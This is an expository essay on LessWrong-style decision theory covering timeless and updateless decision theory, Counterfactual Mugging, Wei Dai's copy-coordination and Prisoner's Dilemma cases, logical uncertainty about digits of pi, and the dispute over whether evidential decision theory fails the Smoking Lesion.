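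Yudkowsky uses Parfit's Hitchhiker to argue that this class of problems is fair. The driver spends $20 on food and gas for each passenger and wants $100 back. To him, a passenger might as well be a black box that either produces $100 in town or doesn't, so he isn't rewarding irrationality. Anyone who deals with other intelligent beings will meet some who act on predictions of their behavior. Yudkowsky adds that even a very slight dependence on such predictions makes CDT's calculations slightly wrong.

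He also presents a case in which a causal decision theorist would pay to avoid information, an objection critics had raised against EDT. Suppose an infallible Predictor fills the closed box in advance 90% of the time, and otherwise fills it after seeing what the agent takes. A CDT agent who doesn't know which will happen takes one box, because there is a 10% chance that doing so causes the million to be there, and she gets $1,000,000. Before the Predictor acts, a friend offers to tell her which it will be. If she listens, she will take both boxes whenever the Predictor goes first, and her expected payoff falls to 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900. She would therefore pay up to $899,100 not to know. She might answer that the knowledge itself does her no harm and that she is paying to influence the forecast. A TDT agent takes one box in either case and has no reason to avoid the friend.

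Yudkowsky overstates his case in saying that a causal decision theorist who can bind herself in advance would resolve to act like Gloria in *every* decision-determined problem. His own follow-up post describes a successor like Son-of-CDT, which still follows CDT when the rewrite can't affect the forecast. An agent that rewrites itself by CDT's standards would therefore not fully adopt TDT.

### Why TDT pays the driver but not the Predictor

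Under TDT, the hitchhiker who has reached town pays the $100, even though she already knows that the driver picked her up and did not bind herself in advance to pay. The driver's decision depends on his forecast of her output, so her rescue comes after the output node in the graph, and TDT does not hold it fixed. When she sets the output to "refuse", she recalculates the rescue and finds that he would have left her in the desert.

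In Counterfactual Mugging, the coin doesn't depend on the agent's output. She conditions on the coin having landed tails, and this stays fixed when she sets the output. The Predictor's forecast does change, but it affects her payoff only on heads. TDT therefore refuses to pay, as CDT and EDT do.

Someone can make TDT recommend paying by redrawing the graph to include the heads outcome as a second situation that the agent still cares about, with an arrow from her output to the $10,000. Paying is then worth $4,950 on average again. But this result depends on how that person drew the graph or chose the agent's values, and TDT gives no reason to include the second situation. Yudkowsky considered this an open problem and wrote in his sketch that Nesov and Dai may have solved it with updateless decision theory, which evaluates responses without discarding possibilities that observation has ruled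 out.

This refusal doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim about decision-determined problems, because the claim covers only decisions the agent is certain to face, and nobody asks her for $100 if the coin lands heads. Yudkowsky uses Parfit's Hitchhiker to defend the fairness of this class of problems, but that case may fall outside it. Read strictly, the condition excludes Parfit's Hitchhiker too, because a passenger left in the desert never has to decide whether to pay.

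### Dai's Prisoner's Dilemma

TDT also gives an argument for cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same program. Suppose each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The two copies produce the same output, so setting it to "cooperate" yields 5 and setting it to "defect" yields 1. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had called this kind of reasoning superrationality, and Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of it.

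In a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai used the same payoffs to construct a case in which CDT does better. Omega has two programs that follow TDT, and you submit a third. Omega's programs can read your program's source code, but each has an even chance of playing against yours or against the other TDT program, and doesn't know which. If you submit a program that follows CDT, it will defect. Each of Omega's programs then compares two options:

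```
cooperate:  ½ × 5 + ½ × 0  =  2.5
defect:     ½ × 1 + ½ × 1  =  1
```

If you submit a CDT program, Omega's programs cooperate and yours gets 6 by defecting. If you submit a TDT program, everyone cooperates and yours gets 5. So you should submit a CDT program, even if you follow TDT yourself. Dai added that if you had to play in person for high enough stakes, you would rewrite yourself to defect. He specified that Omega's programs can't rewrite themselves, so your doing so doesn't imply that they do the same. He concluded that TDT is not reflectively consistent.

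Yudkowsky replied that the case falls outside the class for which he had claimed consistency. Omega's programs respond to how your program's choice depends on theirs, as well as to the choice itself, so two programs that both defect could get different payoffs. This reply is correct, but it makes the guarantee less useful. If other agents can read your code, they will often care about how you reason as well as what you do, and TDT was supposed to help most in these settings.

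He also doubted that the advantage would last. If submitting a CDT program is sensible, it is unclear why anyone submitted the two TDT programs. If three people all followed Dai's advice, their programs would all defect, and each person would get 1 instead of 5. The TDT programs might also defect against any CDT program to discourage people from submitting one. Whether this threat works depends on which side counts as committing first when each is predicting the other, and Yudkowsky had no answer to that.

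### Drawing the graph

All these results assume that someone has already drawn the right graph. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general procedure for drawing one, particularly when one computation reasons about another without running it, or when two computations are similar but not identical. The description of a thought experiment usually supplies the graph, but he thought that finding the causal structure of the real world was as hard as building a complete artificial intelligence. He still considered TDT an improvement on versions of CDT that take the relevant counterfactuals as given.

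The follow-up post suggests a test for Newcomb's Problem. An arrow should run from the agent's output to the forecast only if nothing else she can learn about herself screens off her choice from the forecast. If a predictor asks only whether she is a philosophy student, as in the story that Neal repaired, her answer screens off her choice. Her output then has no effect on the forecast, so TDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. But the test assumes that she can fully inspect her own mind, which a program might be able to do but a person can't.

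Drescher described a deeper problem in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, posted in February 2010. He had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky had answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing that C has a certain output lets you infer something new about D's output.

Drescher's counterexample uses transparent boxes. The Predictor infallibly simulates whether you will take one box if you see the million. It also picks a very distant digit of pi and computes whether that digit is zero, which you can only say has a 10% chance of being true. It puts the million in the large box if exactly one of two statements is true:

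- You would take one box on seeing the million.
- The digit is zero.

You see the million, so you know that exactly one of two statements is true, that you take one box or that the digit of pi is zero. If you take one box, you can infer that the digit isn't zero, and if you take both, you can infer that it is. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on your choice. If you wanted the digit to be zero strongly enough, say because of a side bet, then under TDT you should take both boxes.

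Nobody can choose a digit of pi, so taking both boxes does nothing for the side bet. Over many rounds with different digits, 10% of the digits would be zero whether people take one box or both on seeing the million. Those who take one box would find the million in 90% of rounds and those who take both in only 10%, so taking both boxes loses money.

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of his theory was unfinished and suggested two repairs. One was to build a graph of mathematics itself, showing which mathematical facts make others true. He preferred the other, which treats facts learned by looking at the world differently from facts learned by reasoning. You know that exactly one statement is true because you saw the money. The graph should therefore have arrows to the money from both your choice and the digit:

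```
output of the computation  --->  simulation  --->  money in the box
digit of pi                --->  money in the box
```

Changing the output now changes the money and leaves the digit alone.

Yudkowsky applied the same idea to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Omega tells you that you and a certain Agent X will make the same choice. This isn't necessarily a reason to cooperate, because Agent X could be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. If Omega found the match by simulating you and reading the paper, your choice has no influence on X. Yudkowsky proposed that you control X only if your reason for expecting a match doesn't depend on somebody having already computed your choice, though he conceded that this rule looked a bit ad hoc. Some readers still thought you should cooperate, because Omega's statement leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as possibilities.

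Drescher doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between looking and reasoning. If you give a conjecture to a theorem-proving program and read its answer on a screen, you have learned a mathematical fact by looking at a physical object. Conversely, the Predictor could deduce from the laws of physics that the million is in the box and tell you so while your eyes are closed, giving you a mathematical proof of what you would otherwise have seen.

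The other repair requires logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions that a fixed computation gives a different output from its actual one. If a program outputs "both boxes", supposing that it outputs "one box" creates a contradiction, from which classical logic lets you prove anything, including that 2 = 1. One reader objected that a graph of mathematics would therefore not show what depends on what. Another pointed out that mathematical facts imply one another in circles, while a causal graph cannot contain loops.

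Drescher also asked why, if someone did find a reliable way to work out what would follow from a different output, they would use it only to add arrows to a causal graph. An agent could instead apply it directly to the whole problem and work out what payoff would follow from each choice. Dai said this was essentially his own approach, and that he still didn't understand why TDT needed the extra machinery.

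## Updateless decision theory

Dai's alternative, updateless decision theory (UDT), does not use causal graphs and judges each response from the starting point of view, before any observation. *Towards a New Decision Theory* described it before it had that name. When Yudkowsky congratulated him on perhaps having solved one of the problems on his list, Dai credited Nesov with the solution to Counterfactual Mugging and himself only with understanding it and stating it more clearly.

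### An algorithm that looks for itself in the world

Dai asks you to imagine that you are the decision algorithm of an AI. You have your own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all your memories and sensory data, and you have to return an output, Y. The problem is to work out what S should be, so you can't find Y by running S.

Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other output Z. Any program that calls S with input X would receive Y and continue running with it. Some programs don't call S but contain different code that always gives the same output as S, so your choice of Y also determines what that code returns. A Predictor's model of you could be either kind of program. Dai treats the physical universe as a program too, one that calls S wherever you make a decision.

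You don't know which program describes your universe, so your designer gives you a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might run. In the simplest case, each program has a probability and each possible run has a utility. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula:

```
value of Y on input X  =  sum over E of  M(X, Y, E) × U(E)
```

Each E describes one way for all the programs on the list to run, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they would run that way if S returned Y on input X. You return the Y with the highest expected utility.

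Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition". You can't follow every program to its end, so you need a way to guess what a computation would yield. Dai leaves open how to do this, and describes maximizing expected utility as a placeholder until someone works out how to handle mathematical uncertainty. He also leaves open how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs.

This procedure never sets a program's probability to zero. A program that neither calls S on input X nor depends on what S would return there adds the same amount to the value of every Y, so you can ignore it. A program that does depend on that output still counts, even if your observations show that you are somewhere else. LessWrong's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes this first version as EDT that does not condition on observations.

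### Counterfactual Mugging as a program

Dai wrote Counterfactual Mugging as a short Python program in which the agent starts with $100. With the coin labelled as in Nesov's post, it looks like this:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if S("tails") == "give $100":
            balance -= 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if Omega_Predict(S, "tails") == "give $100":
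            balance += 10000
```

The agent has just received the input "tails". It considers both runs of the program, each with a weight of one half, and works out the final balance for each output:

| Output of S on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying is better by $4,950, the same difference Nesov's readers had calculated from the perspective before the toss. TDT conditions on the coin having landed tails, but UDT uses "tails" only to identify which output it is choosing. That output also affects the heads case through the prediction, so UDT still includes that case when calculating expected value.

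The table assumes a perfect Predictor. In general, the agent must examine the prediction function and judge how closely it tracks S, though with these payoffs even a weak link is enough.

### How an agent can learn without updating

Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to show how an agent that never updates can still learn. A program draws the balls one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, it calls S with the list of colors so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. The score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that S gave to the color that came up. The agent wants the highest average score over all possible orders.

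Suppose the first ball was red, so that four red and five white balls remain. The program uses S's answer to the input "red" only in runs that begin with a red ball, so only those runs affect the choice of answer. In them, the next ball is red 4/9 of the time, so the answer with the best average score is 4/9. A Bayesian who updated on the first draw would also say 4/9.

An agent that always said one half would score −10 over the ten draws. One that always gave the proportion of red balls remaining would score about −7.98, whatever order the balls came in. UDT therefore recommends the same predictions as ordinary Bayesian reasoning, although the agent doesn't rule out any possible order.

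UDT and ordinary updating can recommend different acts only when an agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where it doesn't make that observation. Nesov's problem meets this condition because the Predictor responds to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. The urn problem doesn't, since what the agent would say after one draw has no effect on what happens after a different draw.

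### Why judge from the earlier point of view

AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, summarizes the theory as choosing the strategy with the highest *unconditional* expected utility. He applies it to Parfit's Hitchhiker, assigning 0 to being left in the desert, 10 to reaching town, and −1 to paying. A passenger who first conditions on being in town compares 9 for paying with 10 for refusing, and refuses. Under UDT she pays, because the strategy of paying is worth 9 and the strategy of refusing is worth 0.

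UDT recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to at the start, so it doesn't matter when somebody asks her to decide. LessWrong's page compares this with what the older theories recommend in Counterfactual Mugging, assuming that the Predictor scans the agent before it tosses the coin:

| When the agent has to decide | CDT | EDT | UDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
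| After the scan, before she learns the result | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After she learns the result | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The EDT column assumes that she treats her choice as strong evidence about the Predictor's simulation. Both the EDT and CDT columns assume that she assigns zero probability to being the simulation herself.

This consistency is the main argument for UDT, particularly for a machine that could rewrite its own code. But readers who refused to pay because they had learned the result can accept the whole table and still refuse. AlephNeil defends UDT more ambitiously, saying that it comes from a view on which all outcomes of a random event happen in parallel universes and a person does not differ in principle from an automaton that functions identically. On that view, the Predictor's simulation is another instance of the player, and the heads outcome is as real as the tails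 one. To exclude this reason for paying, Nesov stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches.

*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests keeping the recommendations but changing the explanation. On this account, the reason to pay comes from outside decision theory and is something like cooperation with your past self. This may be easier to accept than the claim that paying is the best choice after the coin lands tails. It also makes the disagreement easier to see, because you can ask how much you owe a past self who never asked for anything.

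UDT also gives a definite answer in Chappell's story about Joe, who ignores threats. If the figures used earlier reflect Joe's starting beliefs, UDT requires him to ignore Tom even on the day of the glitch, when he knows that doing so will kill him. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt UDT, even if they like its answer to Newcomb's Problem.

### UDT 1.1 and the two copies

In February 2010, Dai found a problem for which his theory gave the wrong answer. The Predictor copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

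Suppose you are copy 1. To evaluate A, you need to know what copy 2 would choose if you chose A. If your choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry your choosing B implies that it chooses B. Both options are then worth nothing, which can't be right. If your choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then your choosing B implies that it chooses A, and both options are worth $10. You are indifferent, so you might as well choose A. But copy 2 runs the same code and reasons the same way, so it also chooses A, and neither of you gets anything.

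Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete policies. There are four:

| Answer on input 1 | Answer on input 2 | Each copy gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies have the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, say by taking the policy that comes first in the table. Copy 1 then looks up its number and answers A, and copy 2 answers B. In McAllister's notation, *f* is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the mathematical intuition now says how the programs would run if the agent followed *f*:

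```
value of f  =  sum over E of  M(f, E) × U(E)
f*          =  the f with the highest value
response to input X  =  f*(X)
```

As McAllister points out, the search for *f\** doesn't depend on any input. The agent can do it once, remember the result, and look up its response whenever an input arrives.

One reader thought the repair was unnecessary, because an agent using the original version would succeed if its mathematical intuition happened to be that S returns A on input 1 and B on input 2. Another called this cheating, because it puts the solution into the intuition by hand. Both have a point, since the old formula allows the right answer but doesn't give the agent a way to find it.

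LessWrong's page gives a case in which an agent and a simulation of it should make the same choice. The agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if the simulation, which saw the other result, would choose differently. Suppose the agent believes that the simulation picks $10 with probability *r*, whatever the agent chooses. Under the original rule, choosing $10 is worth 10*r* and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − *r*), so the agent chooses $10 if *r* is above two thirds. Under UDT 1.1, the agent compares policies and always chooses $20.

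The repair works because both copies have the same code and the same preferences. In the example, reasoning about correlated choices failed to coordinate an agent even with its own copy, so Dai saw little reason to expect it to produce fair agreements between agents with different preferences.

### No-mega

A reader of Nesov's original post proposed a second being, called No-mega, that rewards the opposite behavior. No-mega doesn't ask you to decide anything. It predicts whether you would have paid if you had met the Predictor instead and been asked for $100, and it gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing otherwise.

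The reader then imagined a magic box. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability *p*. Otherwise the Predictor comes out and plays Nesov's game. Before you open the box, the two policies are worth:

```
pay the Predictor:     (1 − p) × 4,950
refuse the Predictor:   p × 10,000
```

Paying is better when 4,950(1 − *p*) is more than 10,000*p*, or when *p* is below 4,950 / 14,950, about 0.331. Outside the box story, by the same calculation, you should pay only if you initially thought the Predictor's game was at least about twice as likely as No-mega's.

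Some readers thought that meeting the Predictor would settle the matter, because you would then know that it exists and still have no reason to believe in No-mega. An agent that updates can argue this way, but a UDT agent can't, because its response to the Predictor's request also determines what No-mega does in the worlds where No-mega appears, and those worlds keep their original weight. Another reader reported that Nesov had conceded he didn't know what he would do if the Predictor approached him in real life, since he couldn't say which kind of being was more common.

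One reply was that unlikely beings cancel out, because for every being that rewards people who would pay, there could be another that seems just as probable and rewards people who would refuse. The Predictor would be an exception, because its opposite would have to claim to be the Predictor while doing the reverse, and in the story, the Predictor is honest. A critic answered that if honesty changes the probabilities, some of the other pairs will no longer balance either.

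A better reply is that the thought experiment doesn't include No-mega. Yudkowsky also pointed out that he could win No-mega's money if it predicted what he would do *knowing about No-mega*. This protects UDT's verdict on Nesov's problem as written, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the theory, who has to know her starting probabilities for every being that might reward or punish her for things she never does. CDT doesn't need these probabilities, which one reader considered a serious advantage.

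### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In September 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin flip with a mathematical fact. The Predictor tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, the Predictor would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid if it were even.

Unlike a coin toss, a digit of pi could not have come out differently. Nesov thought this difference shouldn't matter, and described how a Predictor might handle such a case. Suppose the game is about the 10,001st digit, which is 5. The Predictor needs to know what you would have done if it were even. Running your code unchanged won't show this, because the code will compute the digit and get an odd number. So the Predictor replaces the step that checks whether the digit is odd with the answer "no", and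 sees whether the edited program pays.

One reader asked what would happen if the game were about whether 0 is even. Nesov answered that the same kind of edit would be much harder, because a mind uses that fact in so many places. The reader then argued that there is no objective answer to what you would do if a false mathematical statement were true, because the result depends on how the Predictor edits the code. An agent that knew the Predictor's method would rewrite itself to get the reward, so no decision theory could be reflectively consistent across all such problems. The difficulty disappears if the Predictor asks only what you would do if somebody *told* you that the digit was even, since it can then run your code on that input.

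Dai suggested that the agent should doubt its own code, because the edited copy can't tell that it has been edited. An agent that calculates the digit and finds it even should therefore wonder whether it is the copy, and act as though it didn't know the digit. This leads it to pay without supposing that pi could have been different. Like Aaronson's argument about simulations, Dai's applies only if the Predictor works in a particular way, in this case by editing a copy of the agent.

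*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a stronger argument for paying. An AI that can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a program that can, and the program will play the game on its behalf. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay when the digit is even, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers odd and even equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, so it should write a program that pays. If the AI may later become that more powerful program, reflective consistency seems to require it to keep its early probabilities about mathematics forever, and so to pay even when the fact is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

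Dai had raised a similar difficulty in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). Two parties building an AI together could agree now on how much weight to give each one's goals, or let the AI set the weights later by a formal rule. Weights chosen now will probably look wrong once the AI knows more mathematics. But waiting may leave one party worse off than a bargain made in ignorance would have.

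Readers suggested several ways to avoid paying for 2 + 2 = 4. One reader proposed that the Predictor compare proofs. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses", the Predictor should conclude that the agent would have paid. This works only if facts about the agent are easier to prove than the digit. For something like 1 = 1, the AI would have known the answer when it wrote the program and would never have accepted the bet. A UDT agent might then have a reason to pay only for facts that were once hard for it.

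Another reader thought that UDT didn't cover the case. A UDT agent learns where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds from an ordinary observation, but it learns about the worlds themselves from a mathematical discovery, such as what the programs on its list will do. The argument for ignoring the first kind of information doesn't obviously extend to the second, and this reader tentatively answered that the agent shouldn't pay.

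Even the figure of one half is open to question. *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* points out that the agent also needs a prior over how the Predictor picked its question. Digits of pi are odd about half the time. But if the Predictor tends to ask about the first digit of some enormous power, about 61% of those digits are odd, because low first digits are more common. MBlume had raised much the same question about the urn with one marble, and UDT specifies only that the agent should use the probabilities it started with.

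For this, the agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements before it has worked out whether they are true, and nobody had a good account of how to assign them. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt made in September 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. The method gives each complete mathematical theory a "quality" between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that the theory passes a randomly chosen test of consistency. A statement has the same quality as the best theory that contains it. This allows false statements to differ in quality, but the method ran into trouble with what the agent *would* do if a digit of pi were different, which the Predictor has to know. *Two Types of Updatelessness* considers whether an agent should stop being fully updateless in cases like Nesov's, where the benefit goes to a self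 who doesn't exist, or whether reflective consistency itself will have to be abandoned. In 2026, LessWrong's page on UDT still described logical uncertainty as lacking a proper formalization.

### Dai's later doubts

Dai eventually stopped most of his work on decision theory and turned to the question of how philosophy makes progress at all. In September 2023, he wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". He explained that UDT had looked like a clear advance early on because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew how long the remaining ones would stay open.

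Several of his worries are about whether people could follow the theory. UDT assumes that the agent has its own source code and can reason about which other programs will behave as it does. People have no such code, so it isn't clear how they should judge whether their choices correlate with anyone else's.

People also seem to have what Dai calls indexical values, which refer to "me" or "now". UDT's utility function applies to whole histories of the world, so it can't represent a preference about which person in that history is you. Suppose you are about to be copied, and one copy will be able to give up $100 so that the other gets $10,000. Beforehand, you would want the first copy to pay, since you might be either one. Afterwards, a selfish copy would rather keep the money. UDT avoids this change of mind by assuming that the agent never had such selfish preferences. One commenter replied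 that committing to care about your copies is always sensible, and that failing to do so is a defect of rationality, like repeatedly putting off an unpleasant task. But Dai was asking what to do about the values that people have, not only what an ideal agent would value.

He also extended his Prisoner's Dilemma to a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents, in which a few unidentified CDT agents do better than the rest. Some readers compared this to any situation in which people wrongly think you are like them. A small group of UDT agents could do the same if they knew they were a minority and could defect together. Others replied that the advantage isn't symmetrical, since a few UDT agents among many CDT agents gain nothing. A CDT agent in the first population therefore has no reason to adopt UDT, which makes it harder to call UDT an improvement by everyone's standards.

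Bargaining creates another problem, which LessWrong writers call a commitment race. If two agents can predict each other, each may gain by committing to a tough demand before thinking about what the other will do. An agent that ignores what it later learns can hold to its demand, but if both agents do this and their demands conflict, both lose. Dai observed that the race extends to the order in which agents work out mathematical facts about each other, so being updateless about mathematics may make the race worse.

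A researcher working on a different mathematical theory of agents disagreed that the subject had stalled. The researcher thought that later work supports the intuition behind UDT and many of its verdicts, even though none of the early formal versions is correct. The researcher took Dai to be saying that UDT might have been "the wrong turn entirely". Dai called that a little stronger than he would have put it, "but basically yes". He said that his tendency to be skeptical of new ideas had served him well, except when he paid little attention to a message from the inventor of Bitcoin.

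## The Smoking Lesion reread after the formal theories

TDT and UDT were supposed to improve on both CDT and EDT. But EDT already takes one box in Newcomb's Problem, so anyone who wanted a new theory had to show that EDT fails in some other problem. In 2009, Yudkowsky cited the Smoking Lesion as proof that it does, and LessWrong added a reference entry for the case, *Smoking lesion*, in 2010. In February 2022, an editor added a short explanation of why CDT and EDT answer as they do. By then, people on the site had been arguing for about ten years over whether EDT gives the answer attributed to it.

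Most writers agreed that the agent should smoke. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses the lesion as its running example because the problem seems relatively uncontroversial. Neal knows of nobody who thinks the agent should abstain in the usual story, though a few people on LessWrong did. The dispute was over whether an agent who follows EDT would abstain. If she would smoke, the case is no objection to EDT.

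### Can an agent that follows EDT be in the story?

From 2012, some LessWrong writers argued that the standard story is either incomplete or contradictory. Suppose that everyone in a group follows EDT and has the same beliefs and desires. If EDT recommends exactly one act, they all do it, so within the group the lesion can't be correlated with smoking. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

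1. An agent that follows EDT does whatever her calculation recommends.
2. The lesion can therefore affect her choice only by changing the inputs to the calculation, such as her desires, or by changing which rule she uses.
3. If it changes the inputs, she can take them into account before she chooses, and the choice itself tells her nothing more. This is the tickle defence.
4. If it changes the rule, she already knows that she follows EDT, so again the choice tells her nothing more.
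5. If it changes neither, the correlation comes from people who decide in some other way, and it doesn't apply to her.
6. So smoking is never bad news for her, and EDT recommends it.

The LessWrong writers concluded that an agent who applies the correlation to herself has mistaken beliefs. One compared this to the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", since no decision theory gives good advice to someone with the wrong probabilities. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise accepted that her statistics must come from people who choose differently.

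Another reader replaced the lesion with one that makes people jump into active volcanoes. Everyone who has it jumps, and nobody else does. A defender of EDT answered that these people might all be following the rule "jump if you have the lesion". Someone who decides by EDT follows a different rule, so she can't infer from their record whether her own decision would indicate that she has the lesion.

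Step 4 has a problem if the agent is certain that she follows EDT and that EDT recommends abstaining. She then gives smoking a probability of zero, so her chance of cancer conditional on smoking is undefined and EDT can't compare the two acts. One reader noticed that this makes the theory circular, because what EDT recommends depends on her conditional probabilities, and those depend on what she thinks EDT recommends. Someone replied that she only has to suppose that she *sees herself* smoking, not that EDT recommends it. But if she knows that she follows EDT, seeing herself smoke implies that EDT recommends it. She therefore needs some doubt about what she will do, and with that doubt her choice may still be evidence of the lesion.

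### Deciding to abstain and not smoking

*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* defends EDT differently, by separating the decision to abstain from the fact of not smoking. Its main example is a farmer who wants rain. EDT supposedly recommends that he turn on the sprinklers, because they make the ground wet and wet ground is evidence of rain. But A can be evidence for B, and B for C, without A being evidence for C. For example, learning that a die roll is even raises the chance that it is a 4 from 1/6 to 1/3. Rolling a 2 guarantees an even number but rules out a 4.

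The farmer knows from experience that rain is no more likely on days when he runs the sprinklers, so EDT gives him no reason to run them. According to the essay, running them would be his best choice if he knew only the two correlations.

The same reasoning applies to smoking. Not smoking because you can't stand tobacco is good news about your cancer risk. If you would enjoy smoking and abstain only to avoid cancer, the news is neutral, because the story implies that people who quit for this reason get cancer as often as people who continue. An EDT agent should therefore ignore cancer when deciding whether to smoke.

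Unlike Eells's version of the tickle defence, this one is meant to preserve the case for taking one box. Someone who plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against her duplicate needn't ask why she is cooperating, because the duplicate will cooperate for the same reason. Likewise, if the Predictor is accurate regardless of people's motives, taking one box for any reason is good news.

However, the story gives no figures for people who abstain to avoid cancer. The essay infers how they fare from the premise that smoking is harmless. A critic could call this causal reasoning under another name, as Vassend does with sophisticated EDT. The essay's answer is that causation is only a convenient shorthand for what we have learned from conditional probabilities. A commenter objected that conditional probabilities alone don't determine what causes what, because different causal graphs can fit the same probabilities.

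### Which people count as evidence

Critics of the LessWrong argument thought it would excuse an agent from learning almost anything from other people. Suppose that everyone known to have jumped off a cliff was drunk, and that none of them followed EDT. An agent who ignored their deaths because she decides differently would make a serious mistake. CDT can treat the cliff and the smoking lesion differently because its graph has an arrow from the fall to the death but none from smoking to cancer, whereas EDT has only the probabilities. A defender can reply that the agent also knows a lot about falling from a height, and that this knowledge belongs in her probabilities.

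Other critics pointed out that a thought experiment may stipulate its probabilities. One told a story about a professor of decision analysis who avoided oil examples when he taught petroleum engineers, because if he said that a well had a 40% chance of striking oil, they asked what kind of rock it was. Asking how the lesion makes people smoke may miss the point in the same way. But the professor's 40% was about a particular well, while the lesion figures describe a population, and the dispute is over whether they also describe the agent who is deciding.

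The most damaging objection was that EDT doesn't determine whose records the agent should use. If she uses only the records of people who decide exactly as she does, she may have no data. If she uses everyone's records and keeps all the correlations, she abstains from smoking. She could also use everyone's records and discard the correlations she thinks her way of deciding has broken, but EDT doesn't determine which ones those are.

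Readers of *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* ran into this problem with a vaccine. With one reader's corrections to the numbers, the example works like this. Low-risk people make up 80% of the population, and high-risk people the other 20%. A tenth of the population has taken the vaccine, including many high-risk people, who make up 85% of the vaccinated. The infection rates are:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
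| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk people | 9% | 11% |
| High-risk people | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 26.9% | 14.7% |

The vaccine helps both groups, but vaccinated people are infected more often overall because so many of them were at high risk to begin with. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. Should you vaccinate a child if you don't know which group she is in?

The essay's author answered that if these conditional probabilities were all he knew, he wouldn't vaccinate the child. He would even have to commit to refusing the vaccine after learning the child's group. The reader who corrected the numbers agreed that the example didn't refute EDT, but he would vaccinate. He gave the child an 80% chance of being low-risk whether or not she gets the vaccine, which makes her chance of infection 13.2% with it and 16.8% without.

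Both men defended EDT but reached opposite answers from the same table. The second answer is clearly better, but it assumes that vaccinating the child is no evidence about her group. That is usually true when a parent decides without knowing the group. Someone following CDT would also assume it, but EDT's formula doesn't require it.

One defender of EDT proposed treating the decision as a separate event. Fast sprinters often wear gold medals, but if you know that someone has just decided to put one on, the medal no longer suggests that she is fast. A critic answered that sensible rules for such an "arbitrary decision" would turn out to be the standard axioms of potential outcomes, a formalism for describing what interventions do. EDT would then give the same advice as CDT in a different notation. This is less of a problem for someone who only wants EDT to recommend smoking than for someone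 who also wants it to recommend taking one box, since CDT recommends taking both.

### When her own choice really is evidence

One LessWrong reader took the opposite approach and asked what must be true in the story for EDT to recommend abstaining. The agent's estimate of her own chance of having the lesion has to rise when she chooses to smoke. Someone who has argued for years that people should smoke in such cases will not change her estimate when she smokes, because she knows she is following her principles. The case is therefore not a counterexample to EDT for her.

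To exclude such people, he added two conditions. In the past, the lesion has always accompanied the choice to smoke, however the person reached that choice, and everyone has chosen in a psychologically normal way, so nobody can say the lesion overrode the agent's decision. He agreed that EDT then recommends abstaining, but he no longer saw anything wrong with that advice. He thought that telling the agent to smoke and calling it "just too bad" that she must now expect cancer was the same mistake as telling her to take both boxes and calling it too bad that the million isn't there.

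This creates a dilemma for critics of EDT. If the correlation is loose, the agent can discount it. If critics stipulate that it holds for her too, the case becomes more like Newcomb's Problem, and people become less sure that she should smoke. This doesn't trouble causal decision theorists, who recommend smoking and two-boxing anyway. It matters more for Yudkowsky, who needed a case where EDT recommends abstaining and is clearly wrong to do so.

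### Agents unsure of their own preferences

Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) tries to supply one. To steelman an argument is to rebuild it in its strongest form, and Demski, a decision theory researcher, rebuilds the Smoking Lesion for agents who are unsure of their own preferences. The inputs to these agents' calculations can then differ in ways they cannot take into account, so step 3 of the argument fails.

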